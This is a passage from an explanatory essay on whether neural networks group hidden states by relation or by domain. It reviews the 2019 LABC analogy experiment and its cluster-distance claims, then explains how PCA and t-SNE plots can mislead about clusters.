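# Do neural networks group their hidden states by relation or by domain?

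## Relations, domains and hidden states

An analogy carries a pattern from one kind of content to another. Suppose one row of three pictures shows a shape growing from small to medium to large, and a second row has two pictures of a line, first pale grey and then mid-grey. Most people would complete the second row with a dark line. The two rows have almost nothing in common except progression, which is an example of a *relation*. A relation holds among several items and can recur with different content. Shape size and line colour are *domains*, the kinds of content in which a relation appears.

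Neural networks are programs built from many simple numerical units whose connections are adjusted in training. As a network works out an answer to a question of this sort, it produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which researchers can record and compare. These lists might be similar for all progression questions, whatever the domain, or for all shape-size questions, whatever the relation. *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019) compared them in a network trained on picture puzzles with four relations and seven domains, and later researchers have asked similar questions about language models. The answer matters for generalisation, because a network that represents progression the same way in every domain has a fair chance of handling it in a domain where it never practised, whereas if it represents progression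 separately in each domain, practice in one may not help in another.

### Shared attributes and shared relations

The question rests on a distinction from psychology between the attributes two situations share and the relations they share, which Gentner (1983) drew in *Structure-Mapping*. An attribute is a predicate with one argument, such as LARGE(x), and a relation is a predicate with two or more, such as COLLIDE(x, y). When people hear that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system, they carry over the relation REVOLVES AROUND, with the electron in place of the planet and the nucleus in place of the sun, but not the fact that the sun is yellow.

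On this account, analogy is one of several kinds of similarity. Another star system shares both attributes and relations with our solar system, so the comparison is a literal similarity. The atom shares relations with the solar system but few attributes, so that comparison is an analogy. A sunflower only looks like the sun, which Gentner calls a mere appearance match, and coffee has little in common with the solar system.

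Gentner argued against judging analogies simply by counting common features. The number 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, yet people don't find 3:6::2:4 a better analogy than 3:6::200:400, because both depend only on the relation "twice as great as."

In the running example, the size of the shape in one picture is an attribute, since a single picture is enough to state it. Growth is a relation, because it involves several pictures. Gentner uses "domain" for a whole system of objects, like the solar system, whereas a domain in the puzzles is a single property, such as size or colour. The contrast between relation and domain still applies. States grouped by domain would follow the property the puzzle is about, while states grouped by relation would follow the pattern that connects the pictures.

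If neural networks group their hidden states by content, they share a failing with people. When people need an old case to help with a new one, they mostly recall cases that look like it on the surface (Gentner, 2025, *Analogy*). In one experiment Gentner describes, participants had to make a persuasive point by analogy with a film they had seen. Seventy per cent drew on the film when the scenario resembled it on the surface, and 30 per cent when it did not. Researchers now test models that take both images and text on the same contrast between matching objects and matching relations, as in *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026).

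### A hidden state as a point

A *hidden state* is the list of numbers a network holds internally at one step or layer for one input. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. The hidden state in Hill and colleagues' network has 64 numbers, which fix a point in a space nobody can picture, but the same formulas apply there. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) describes both brains and artificial networks this way, with the activity of each unit as one coordinate. In a brain, the same stimulus produces a cloud of points because neurons are noisy and each presentation gives a slightly different point. In an artificial network, a cloud forms because many different questions carry the same label. For example, questions labelled as a progression in shape size can run through different sizes, and the colour of the shapes can vary freely.

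The *centroid* of a cloud is the average of its states, taken coordinate by coordinate. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between two points. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate, so (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 5 apart. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two arrows, ignoring their lengths. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. The arrows of most interest here run from one centroid to another.

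A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a label off hidden states. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the label by whether the sum is above or below a threshold, which amounts to drawing a flat boundary through the space of hidden states. The "linear classifier probe" dates from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews criticisms of the method, including that its evidence is correlational. A successful probe shows that the states contain information about the label, but not that the network depends on it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cautions.

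### Four arrangements of a two-by-two grid

The smallest example that can distinguish grouping by relation from grouping by domain has two relations and two domains. Here the relations are progression and OR (in OR, the third picture contains every value that occurs in either of the first two), and the domains are shape size and line colour. Each of the four combinations has its own centroid. A simple readout learns to tell progression from OR using only shape size, by placing a flat boundary halfway between the two size centroids. It then uses the same boundary for line colour. The coordinates below are invented, and three dimensions are enough to show what can happen.

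| Arrangement | Progression, size | OR, size | Progression, colour | OR, colour | Readout from size, applied to colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by relation | (0, 0, 0) | (8, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (8, 0, 1) | both right |
| Grouped by domain | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (8, 0, 0) | (8, 0, 1) | one right, one wrong |
| Parallelogram | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | (4, 4, 0) | both right |
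| Irregular | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (3, 5, 0) | (1, 0, 5) | both wrong |

Grouping states by relation makes the readout's task easy, because the boundary lies in a wide gap and the colour states fall on the correct sides of it. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar arrangement in the brain activity of monkeys that had to notice unannounced rule changes. The paper also points out that if the points inside a cluster differ only by noise, only the variable that defines the clusters can be recovered. A state that recorded only the relation would therefore be of limited use to a network that still has to complete a row of lines, unless the network kept the domain somewhere else.

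In the row grouped by domain, progression and OR differ in the second coordinate for size and in the third for colour. A readout trained on size uses the second coordinate, which is zero for both colour states, so it labels both as progression and does no better than guessing.

In the parallelogram, relation and domain each have their own direction. The step from progression to OR is (4, 0, 0) in both domains, and the step from size to colour is (0, 4, 0) under both relations. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) explains the benefit with a grid of task rules, BOTH or EITHER crossed with RED or VERTICAL. If switching from BOTH to EITHER shifts the activity in the same direction and by the same amount under RED and VERTICAL, a readout that learns to distinguish BOTH from EITHER under one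 also works under the other. Three corners also determine the fourth. OR in colour equals progression in colour, plus OR in size, minus progression in size. Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed this sum in 1973 as a model of how people solve analogies, and *Extracting and Utilizing Abstract, Structured Representations for Analogy* (Frankland, Webb and colleagues, 2019) writes it as D = (B − A) + C. For "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?", people choose fox, because the step from wolf to fox is roughly the same as the step from horse to donkey.

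A derivation in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) shows how such arrangements let a network answer a question it wasn't trained on. The network learns to add, and assigns each number n a point Eₙ. Training on 0+4 and 1+3, which have the same answer, leads to E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃. Training on 1+5 and 2+4 leads to E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄. It follows that E₃ − E₀ and E₅ − E₂ both equal E₄ − E₁, so E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃. A network trained on 0+5 can then get 2+3 right without having been trained on it. Something similar may happen in language models. By perturbing internal states, *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a representation of relational structure that is separable from the identity of the entities, and the two combine by addition. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, likewise take a parallelogram as the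 ideal case, with the current rule and the current stimulus on separate axes.

If the four corners form a flat parallelogram, no flat boundary can separate one diagonal pair (say, progression in size and OR in colour) from the other pair. Bernardi and colleagues note that moving the corners out of the plane makes this separation possible, and that the readouts for both variables can still carry over well. Real states can therefore form a fairly bent parallelogram and keep most of the benefit of a flat one.

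In the irregular arrangement, the step from progression to OR is (4, 0, 0) for size and (−2, −5, 5) for colour, with a cosine similarity of about −0.27. The readout misclassifies both colour states. Other irregular arrangements would give one or both correct by luck, and the average accuracy over many of them is at chance. Yet a probe trained on all four centroids would separate the relations perfectly, because a flat boundary can split four points in any way if they do not lie in one plane. A probe can therefore be highly accurate in the domains it was trained on even if they share no common code for the relation.

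These arrangements overlap, so a plot that shows clusters by domain doesn't rule out a readout that transfers between domains. Suppose the parallelogram is stretched until its corners are (0, 0) and (1, 0) for size, and (0, 8) and (1, 8) for colour. A plot would show two clumps, one per domain, because the domain centroids lie 8 apart and the relation centroids only 1 apart. A readout trained on size would still get colour right, provided the clouds are narrow enough not to cross the boundary. Distance depends on the length of the steps between centroids, whereas transfer depends mostly on the direction of the step from one relation to the other. When the relation clusters are tight and far apart, these relation steps must be nearly parallel across domains, and in the table's first row their cosine similarity is about 0.98. Well-separated relation clusters therefore imply a readout that works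 across the domains in the plot, but we can't tell from domain clusters alone whether such a readout exists.

"New domain" can also mean either new to the readout or new to the network. Line colour is new to the readout in this exercise, but the network may have been trained on it extensively. If the network was never trained on a domain, the grid does not guarantee that the new states will be close to the old ones.

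### Two senses of "explicit"

Hill and colleagues suggested that their way of training leads a network to "represent relations more explicitly". "Explicitly" can mean two things here. In the weaker sense, a relation is explicit when a simple readout can identify its type from the geometry of the hidden states, for example by telling progression from OR. In the stricter sense, the state also records which item fills which role. REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) and REVOLVES AROUND(sun, planet) are the same type of relation, but only the first is true. A state could fall in a "revolves around" cluster without recording which body revolves around the other.

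Shanahan, Creswell and colleagues (2019), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, had the stricter sense in mind. They complained that in other networks propositions, relations and objects are "smeared across the embedding vector", so they built the PrediNet, in which each part of the output has a fixed meaning. Its parallel units, called heads, each pick out two objects in an image and place both on a set of one-dimensional scales, one for each relation. All heads use the same scales. Each head subtracts one object's value from the other's to get the distance between them on each scale, then appends the two objects' positions in the image. An extended version turns the output into statements that a user can query, written in the logic programming language Prolog.

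The team trained networks on patterns in columns, using simple images of coloured shapes, then froze everything except the final stage and retrained that stage on patterns in rows. The PrediNet reached 85 per cent accuracy, while the four comparison networks stayed at chance. These are toy tasks, but the results make it plausible that the stricter kind of explicitness helps with transfer.

Explicit relations need not show up as clusters, however. The same team took networks trained to report whether two objects matched in colour and in shape, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which projects states onto the directions along which they vary most. Plots of the whole output showed no clear grouping by label for any network, including the PrediNet. Grouping appeared only in some of the PrediNet's individual heads. The groups may have existed in dimensions that a two-dimensional plot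 leaves out, but either way, the lack of visible groups is clearly poor evidence against explicit relations in the strict sense.

In Gentner's account of structure mapping, an analogy matches objects by the roles they play in a shared structure, so the electron corresponds to the planet rather than the sun. Some researchers look for such roles directly in language models. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) describes work that found a small subspace whose cells correspond to entity-relation pairs, and in which swapping activations changes the model's predictions about relations.

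Clusters labelled by relation type cannot provide that kind of evidence. The centroid for "revolves around" is the average of all states with that label, regardless of which item filled which role, so its distance from another centroid is evidence only about explicitness in the weaker sense.

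## The 2019 analogy experiment and its cluster distances

Hill and colleagues asked what an ordinary neural network needs to make analogies, and concluded that the choice of training questions matters more than the network's design. They offer their analysis of hidden states as a possible explanation of why one kind of training works so much better than another. It follows the accuracy results and takes up one paragraph, a small table and a figure.

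### The puzzles and the network

Each question has a source row of three greyscale pictures (panels), a target row with only two, and four candidates for the missing panel. The source row follows one of four relations: progression, OR, AND or XOR. Under AND, the third panel contains only the values that occur in both of the first two, and under XOR only those that occur in exactly one of them. The seven domains, each with ten possible values, are the type and colour of lines, and the type, colour, size, quantity and position of shapes. Properties irrelevant to the question vary freely, which brings the number of possible questions to around ten million. The pictures resemble those in an earlier set of puzzles, which much the same team described in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018).

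In the easiest questions, the right answer makes the target row a copy of the source row. Other questions keep the domain but change the values, and the full analogies change both.

The network has two parts, which are trained together. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture, turns each panel into a list of numbers. A recurrent network then processes these lists one at a time, in the order of three source panels, two target panels and one candidate, and updates its hidden state of 64 numbers after each. A final layer turns the result into a score for that candidate. The network repeats this for all four candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Its only feedback in training is which candidate was right. The training data doesn't label the relation or the domain, so any grouping of hidden states by relation comes from learning to choose the right candidate.

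### Wrong answers that follow the wrong relation

The experiment compares two ways of choosing the incorrect candidates. In normal training, these candidates contain random values from the target domain. In learning analogies by contrasting (LABC), every incorrect candidate completes a relation in the target row, but a different one from the relation in the source row.

In an invented example question, the source row shows OR in shape type: its panels have a triangle and a circle, then a circle and a square, then all three shapes. The target row applies OR to line colour, with greys numbered from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Its first panel has lines in greys 2 and 4, and its second has lines in greys 4 and 6, so the right answer has lines in greys 2, 4 and 6.

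| Training | Right answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 9 | 3 | 5, 7, 10 |
| LABC | 2, 4, 6 (OR) | 4 (AND) | 2, 6 (XOR) | 6, 8 (progression: each grey two steps darker) |

Under normal training, a solver could ignore the source row and still answer correctly, because only one candidate makes the target row follow any rule. Under LABC, all four candidates make the target row follow a rule, so the solver needs the source row to identify the right one. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) explain the method the same way in *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning*. A solver can't rely on checking that a candidate belongs to the target domain or that the completed row satisfies some rule.

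To test whether the shortcut works, Hill and colleagues trained networks that never saw the source row. Such a network reached 97 per cent accuracy with normal wrong answers, but levelled off at 32 per cent with LABC's. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the target row presumably still contains a few clues to the answer. The 97 per cent result shows that a network can do without the source row under normal training, but not that a network which sees the row ignores it.

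### Accuracy on new pairings, domains and values

The main test used new pairings of familiar domains. Of the 49 possible pairings of a source domain with a target domain, the team held back seven, one for each target domain, and trained on the other 42. A network might therefore have practised with shape size as a source and line colour as a target, but never gone from shape size to line colour. On test questions with contrasting, LABC-style wrong answers, the network trained with LABC got 83 per cent right and the normally trained one got 58 per cent.

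Those figures come from the text of the paper. The appendix gives 87 and 48 per cent for what seems to be the same comparison and doesn't explain the difference, but the gap is large in both versions. A network without the source row reached only 32 per cent, even after training on contrasting questions. The normally trained network scored well above that, at 48 per cent, so normal training must have taught it to use some information from the source, though not enough.

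The order reverses on questions with random wrong answers, where the appendix reports 82 per cent for normal training and 70 per cent for LABC. Training on both kinds of question recovers much of the loss.

A harder test left two whole domains, line type and shape colour, out of training. Accuracy on contrasting questions was roughly 80 per cent with LABC and 60 per cent with normal training (the appendix again gives lower figures for normal training, 45 and 50 per cent). Here the domains were new to the network itself, not just to a readout. Hill and colleagues think the network may cope by reusing visual features it has already learned, so that those for line colour also help with shape colour.

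The team also withheld some values in each domain from training. When these values lay between ones seen in training, LABC reached 93 per cent on contrasting questions and normal training reached 45 per cent. When they lay outside the training range, so that the test shapes were darker, larger or more numerous than any in training, the scores were 62 and 43 per cent.

LABC also helped other network designs. On an even mixture of the two kinds of question, it raised the score of a relation network, which compares panels in pairs, from 72 to 95 per cent, and that of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 77 to 82. The recurrent network's reported rise from 79 to 90 per cent is hard to reconcile with the appendix, because its scores of 87 on one half of the test and 70 on the other should average about 79, not 90. The two sets of results may come from different runs, since one averages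 ten networks and the other eight. Every comparison on contrasting or mixed questions favours LABC, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the standard errors suggest.

Finally, the team repeated the main test without pictures. Each item was a list of whole numbers, each position in the list served as a domain, and the relations were functions such as minimum, maximum and sum. Accuracy was 89 per cent with LABC and 25 per cent with random wrong answers, the same as guessing.

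LABC requires somebody to know the relations in advance, so Hill and colleagues also tried to find good wrong answers automatically. When they generated many at random and trained only on those the network scored highest, accuracy was 77 per cent. Much of that seems to have come from random answers that happened to complete a relation, because accuracy fell to 43 per cent when they excluded such answers. A second network, which learned to propose confusing answers, brought accuracy to 62 per cent. The hidden-state analysis covers only the picture puzzles.

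### Distances between the clusters

Hill and colleagues recorded the recurrent network's hidden state just before it read the candidate. The five panels it had read by then are the same for all four candidates, so each question has one such state.

Under LABC, the hidden state must carry some information about the relation. The recurrent network can't go back to the source row, so without enough information to tell an OR answer from an AND answer, it could do little better than guess. The state must also carry the contents of the two target panels, but it no longer needs the shapes in the source row. These requirements don't force the states to cluster by relation, since a separate code for each domain would work as well.

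The team plotted the states with PCA and with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near. The states clustered more by relation than by domain with LABC, and the relation clusters overlapped more with normal training. The table here gives the paper's average distances between clusters, with standard deviations, and a last row of ratios that is not in the paper.

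| Average distance between clusters | LABC | Normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-relation distance | 5.2 (SD 2.2) | 4.4 (SD 2.0) |
| Inter-domain distance | 1.8 (SD 1.8) | 2.0 (SD 1.8) |
| Ratio of the two | 2.9 | 2.2 |

By this measure, both networks separate relations more than domains, though the plots can give the impression that only LABC groups states by relation. Compared with normal training, LABC makes the relation distance about 18 per cent larger and the domain distance 10 per cent smaller.

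The 4.4 for normal training fits the accuracy results, in which the normally trained network seemed to use some information from the source row. That number might also reflect visual cues, if panels from progression questions look different from panels from OR questions.

Hill and colleagues don't say what their standard deviations were calculated across, so it's unclear whether the difference of 0.8 is meaningful. If they used pairs of clusters, the four relations make six pairs, so the uncertainty in each average would be about 0.9 (2.2 divided by the square root of 6), and a difference of 0.8 would be well within the noise. The conclusion is much the same if they used networks, with eight per condition as in the accuracy results. If they used pairs of individual states, the averages could be very precise, but only for the networks they analysed. They also don't report how many networks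 they analysed, or whether the states came from training questions or from questions with new pairings. Only states from new pairings would bear directly on generalisation.

Another problem is that the standard deviation of the inter-domain distance is as large as its average. Distances can't be negative, so a spread that wide suggests many small distances and some large ones. Suppose the two line domains sat at one point and the five shape domains at another, 3.8 away. Ten of the 21 pairs of domains would be 3.8 apart and the other eleven 0 apart. The average would be 1.8 and the standard deviation 1.9, almost exactly the values in the table. There is no evidence that the states looked like this, but a low average is compatible with a sharp split between questions about lines and those about shapes, which would be a kind of grouping by content.

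It is also unclear which domain Hill and colleagues used to colour each state, since most questions have two, one for each row. The choice could greatly affect the inter-domain distance. If the states sorted perfectly by target domain, which the network still needs at this point, but the team labelled them by source domain, each label would collect states from nearly all the target domains. The centroids would then almost coincide, and the inter-domain distance would be close to zero despite the perfect sorting. The relation label avoids this problem because both rows share the relation. If the domain labels did come from the source, the comparison was therefore biased towards relations.

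The paper also doesn't define distance. The caption describes distances "between clusters", which most obviously means the Euclidean distance between centroids but could also mean an average over pairs of individual states. Unlike the distance between centroids, that average would include the spread within each cluster. The paper gives no baseline either, such as the distances after shuffling the labels or in an untrained network, so it's hard to tell whether 1.8 reflects any real grouping by domain, or how much of the 5.2 is due to learning.

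### Whether 5.2 is close to the maximum

Hill and colleagues describe the distances between relations as close to the largest possible. If each of the 64 numbers in a state lies between 0 and 1, two states can differ by at most 1 in each number, so the greatest Euclidean distance between them is √64 = 8.

Whether the numbers lie between 0 and 1 depends on the type of unit. The appendix describes the network only as an "RNN (with 64 hidden units)", and the paper's link to its materials is for the dataset. Units with a logistic output stay between 0 and 1, but those in the textbook recurrent network range from −1 to 1, as do the outputs of its two common refinements, the LSTM and the GRU. With that wider range, two states could differ by 2 in each number, and the maximum distance would be √(64 × 4) = 16. A distance of 5.2 is 65 per cent of the maximum if the numbers lie between 0 and 1, and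 about a third if they lie between −1 and 1. If the network was an LSTM, it also carried forward a second list of numbers besides the hidden state, and the analysis would have missed whatever was stored there.

A maximum of 8 is slightly too strict a test of the claim, because four clusters can't all be 8 apart from one another. A unit between 0 and 1 separates four centroids most when it is 0 for two of them and 1 for the other two, and this separates only four of the six pairs. The average squared distance is therefore at most 64 × 4/6, or about 42.7, and the average distance at most √42.7, or about 6.5. If the units run from 0 to 1, 5.2 is 80 per cent of that limit, which can fairly be called close. If they run from −1 to 1, the limit is about 13 and 5.2 is only 40 per cent of it. The ratios in the table are the same either way.

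The evidence for a link between clusters and generalisation is thin. It comes from comparing only two kinds of training, which differ in more than the spacing of the clusters. Hill and colleagues are suitably tentative, writing that LABC "seems to" make the network represent relations more explicitly and that this "could" explain why it generalises.

Normally trained networks varied a lot in how well they handled new pairings, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across recurrent networks and 21 across relation networks. This variation allowed a better test of the explanation, which was to check whether networks with wider gaps between relations were also more accurate. The explanation would look much stronger if they were, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

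### Reviews and later work

Hill and colleagues presented the work as a poster at ICLR 2019, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The three reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 7, according to a table of that year's submissions in *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2019 OpenReview Data*, by the GitHub user shaohua0116. These scores are about average for an accepted paper, and alone they don't show what the reviewers thought of the cluster distances.

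No one appears to have published a replication of the distances. Researchers have mostly used the dataset to compare accuracy. In *One Self-Configurable Model to Solve Many Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems* (2023), two networks first designed for matrix puzzles reach 91.4 and 93.4 per cent on a version of it. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2019 ones because the test sets differ.

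Other work builds in the separation that Hill and colleagues hoped would emerge from training. *Neural Structure Mapping For Learning Abstract Visual Analogies* splits the solver into two stages, in line with Gentner's account of analogy. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, train their network to predict each puzzle's rule as well as its answer. For the analogy dataset, the rule label has 28 entries, which matches four relations times seven domains. These labels could explain any clustering by relation or domain in that network's hidden states, but not in those of the 2019 network, which never received them.

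## What PCA and t-SNE plots can and cannot show

Researchers were clustering hidden states decades before the 2019 experiment. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland clustered the hidden states of a small recurrent network trained on strings from an artificial grammar. They found that these states contained information about the whole path that led to the current symbol.

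Elman (1990) asked in *Finding Structure in Time* whether a recurrent network could learn kinds of words from word order alone. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, such as "woman smash plate", and trained the network to predict the next word. The code for each word was arbitrary, so nothing in the input marked nouns or animals. After training, he recorded the hidden state (150 numbers) at each of about 27,000 words and averaged the states for each vocabulary item. A clustering program joined similar averages into a tree. The tree's two main branches were nouns and verbs, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate.

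Averaging can produce such a tree without any learning, as Tony Plate pointed out to Elman. A recurrent network's state depends partly on the preceding words, and words of the same kind tend to follow the same words, so their average states will be similar even in an untrained network. Elman therefore clustered all the individual states and found the same tree, with no state in another word's branch. This rules out averaging as the cause, but clustering an untrained network's states would have shown more directly how much of the tree came from learning. Centroids for relations and domains are also averages, so the same caution applies to them.

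Elman also noticed that the states for "boy" divided by position in the sentence, and the states for "girl" divided in much the same way. He described two uses of "John" as having the same spatial relationship to each other as the corresponding uses of "Mary", which is an early description of the parallelogram arrangement.

### PCA step by step

A tree shows which states are similar, but not the directions in which they differ. In *Distributed Representations*, Elman used PCA to find those directions in a second network, which he trained on sentences with relative clauses.

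PCA first centres the states by subtracting the average state from each. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred states vary most. If w is an arrow of length 1, the position of a centred state x along it is w·x, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and the variance along w is the average of (w·x)² over all the states. The second component is the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. A two-dimensional plot shows each state's position along the first two components. The share of variance kept is the variance along those two divided by the total over all components.

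A plot can keep nearly all the variance and still fail to show the relation. In the made-up hidden states below, the first coordinate depends on the domain (4 or −4), the second on whether the pictures are crowded or sparse (3 or −3), and the third on the relation (1 or −1).

| Question | Progression | OR | Position of both on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape size, crowded | (4, 3, 1) | (4, 3, −1) | (4, 3) |
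| Shape size, sparse | (4, −3, 1) | (4, −3, −1) | (4, −3) |
| Line colour, crowded | (−4, 3, 1) | (−4, 3, −1) | (−4, 3) |
| Line colour, sparse | (−4, −3, 1) | (−4, −3, −1) | (−4, −3) |

The average of the eight states is zero, so they are already centred. The variances along the three coordinates are 16, 9 and 1, so the first two components account for 25/26, or 96 per cent, of the total variance. In a plot of those two components, every progression state lands exactly on an OR state. A readout that checks the sign of the third coordinate would distinguish progression from OR for all eight states, in both domains. A later layer could do the same, and could multiply that coordinate by a large weight, so small variance doesn't imply a small effect on the answer.

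This problem arose in practice with Elman's second network. Each of its hidden states had 70 numbers. The second component reflected whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural, the fourth separated nouns from verbs, and the first and eleventh together reflected the depth of nested clauses. A plot of the first two components would not have shown the noun-verb distinction, one of the most basic in the task. In at least one other trained network, the main components show only an easy feature.

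Looking through all 70 components makes it easier to find a pattern by accident. Elman identified the components' roles from the paths of a few chosen sentences. He does report that the pattern for nested clauses held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, which is the kind of check such a search needs.

Gaps on a PCA plot are more trustworthy than overlaps. Projecting points onto a plane can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them, so two states that are far apart on the plot are at least that far apart in the full space. Groups that overlap on the plot may separate along a component it leaves out, as may the overlapping relations in the 2019 plots of the normally trained network. Clusters can also look tighter than they are, because the plot shows their spread in only two directions.

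Other projections can show different groupings of the same states. In *Intersecting regions*, Wiles and Ollila trained a network to reproduce scenes of up to two objects, each with one of three shapes and one of three colours, through a layer of 20 hidden units. They used canonical discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate groups chosen in advance. The hidden states formed clusters arranged by colour when they grouped the 100 possible scenes by colour, and the same states formed clusters arranged by shape when they grouped the scenes by shape.

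The network had both groupings, along different directions, much like relation and domain in the parallelogram, so neither was its only real grouping. But a method that searches for separation will find some even in random numbers, especially with 20 dimensions and only 100 scenes. The separation would be more convincing if it also held for scenes left out of the search.

The hidden states in Wiles and Ollila's network also separated by the number of objects in the scene, a distinction the output didn't require. That separation disappeared in a version with only eight hidden units. A visible grouping may therefore mean only that the network had more capacity than the task required.

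### How t-SNE draws a map

PCA gives most weight to large distances, because they contribute most to variance, while t-SNE gives most weight to near neighbours. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-SNE as a variation on an older method that tended to crowd points into the centre of the map.

The program first converts distances into probabilities. For each state i, it calculates the probability of picking state j as a neighbour:

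p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two states, and the sum runs over every state k other than i. The width σᵢ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. Users set it indirectly by choosing a *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours each state should have and usually lies between 5 and 50. The program adjusts each σᵢ until the entropy of the probabilities is log₂ of the perplexity, the same as for an even choice among that many neighbours. It then combines the two probabilities for each pair into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of states.

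Next, the program places one point per state at random near the centre of a blank map. It calculates a similarity for each pair of points from eᵢⱼ, their distance on the map:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + eᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + eₖₗ²)⁻¹, where the sum runs over all pairs

This curve has a heavy tail, meaning it falls off slowly. It drops to one hundredth of its peak when two points are about 10 apart on the map, whereas the bell curve exp(−e²/2) does so at a distance of about 3. States that are only moderately dissimilar can therefore end up far apart, which relieves the crowding but also creates wide gaps.

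Finally, the program moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of numbers, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Neighbours drawn far apart have a large p and a small q, so they add a lot to the sum, while distant states drawn close together have a small p and add little directly. The standard program multiplies every p by 4 or 12, depending on the version, for the first 250 steps. This *early exaggeration* pulls neighbours into tight clumps with empty space between them, as Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) explain in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*.

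Points that are next to each other on the finished t-SNE map are usually neighbours in the full space, and this is the map's most informative feature. The size of a cluster means little. If one cluster is ten times as wide as another in the full space, its σ values will be about ten times as large, so the probabilities will be the same and the two clusters will look about equally wide on the map. The width of a gap is also a poor guide to the distance between clusters, and the axes have no meaning.

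### The same map from strong and weak clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* how misleading the gaps in a t-SNE plot can be. They measure separation mainly with the *silhouette score*. Each state scores (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to other states with the same label and b is its average distance to the states in the nearest group with a different label. The silhouette score is the average over all states. It is close to 1 when groups are tight and far apart, around 0 when they are not separated, and negative when states tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

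Their first theorem applies to any dataset divided into groups. For any fraction, however small, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's, and t-SNE has exactly the same possible maps for both at every perplexity. So even a map with two perfectly separate clusters does not show how strongly the data are clustered.

The reason is that t-SNE can't detect a constant added to every squared distance. If the constant is C, each term in the formula for p(j|i) becomes

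exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) × exp(−C / 2σ²)

The last factor is the same in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities stay the same, the same σ gives the chosen perplexity, and the map doesn't change.

Suppose states are 1 apart if they belong to the same group and 3 apart if they don't, which gives a silhouette score of (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to each makes them 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become 31.64 and 31.76 and the score drops to 0.004. But with σ = 1, t-SNE still gives each member of a state's own group e⁴ (about 55) times the neighbor probability of each outsider, so the t-SNE map doesn't change.

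Bergam and colleagues built an "impostor" of this kind for a biological dataset of 2,638 points. The impostor's clusters were barely separated, but its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the original dataset's map. The distances between points had the same order in both datasets, so each point kept the same nearest neighbours. In this case, t-SNE exaggerated weak clusters that already existed in the data.

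A dataset that is barely separated in this sense may still have a relation that is easy to read. One way to build such a dataset is to give each state a private coordinate with the value √(C/2), where all other states have 0. Every squared distance between two states then grows by C/2 + C/2 = C. The original coordinates are unchanged, so a readout that used them to tell progression from OR would work as well as before. The silhouette score collapses only because the added distance is so large.

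Random noise in many dimensions has nearly the same effect. Suppose the states for two relations are scattered around centroids that are 8 apart in 64 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The noise adds about 128 to every squared distance, so two states are typically 11.3 apart if they share a relation and 13.9 if they don't. The silhouette score is only 0.18, but a flat boundary halfway between the centroids is four standard deviations from each and would separate the relations almost perfectly. A map with two clear groups would therefore represent these states fairly. Bergam and colleagues accept that the property may be useful for filtering out this kind of noise, so I read their theorem as a warning about the strength of clusters rather than a reason to ignore every cluster on a map.

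The theorem also applies less directly to small networks. An exact impostor of n states needs n − 1 dimensions, so a network like Hill and colleagues', with 64 numbers per state, could produce one only for a plot of at most 65 states. Language models have thousands of numbers per state, so they could produce exact impostors for much larger plots. Many people run PCA before t-SNE to reduce the number of dimensions. The maps are then no longer exactly equal, but Bergam and colleagues still found similar maps for data with very different silhouette scores.

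### Small changes that alter the whole map

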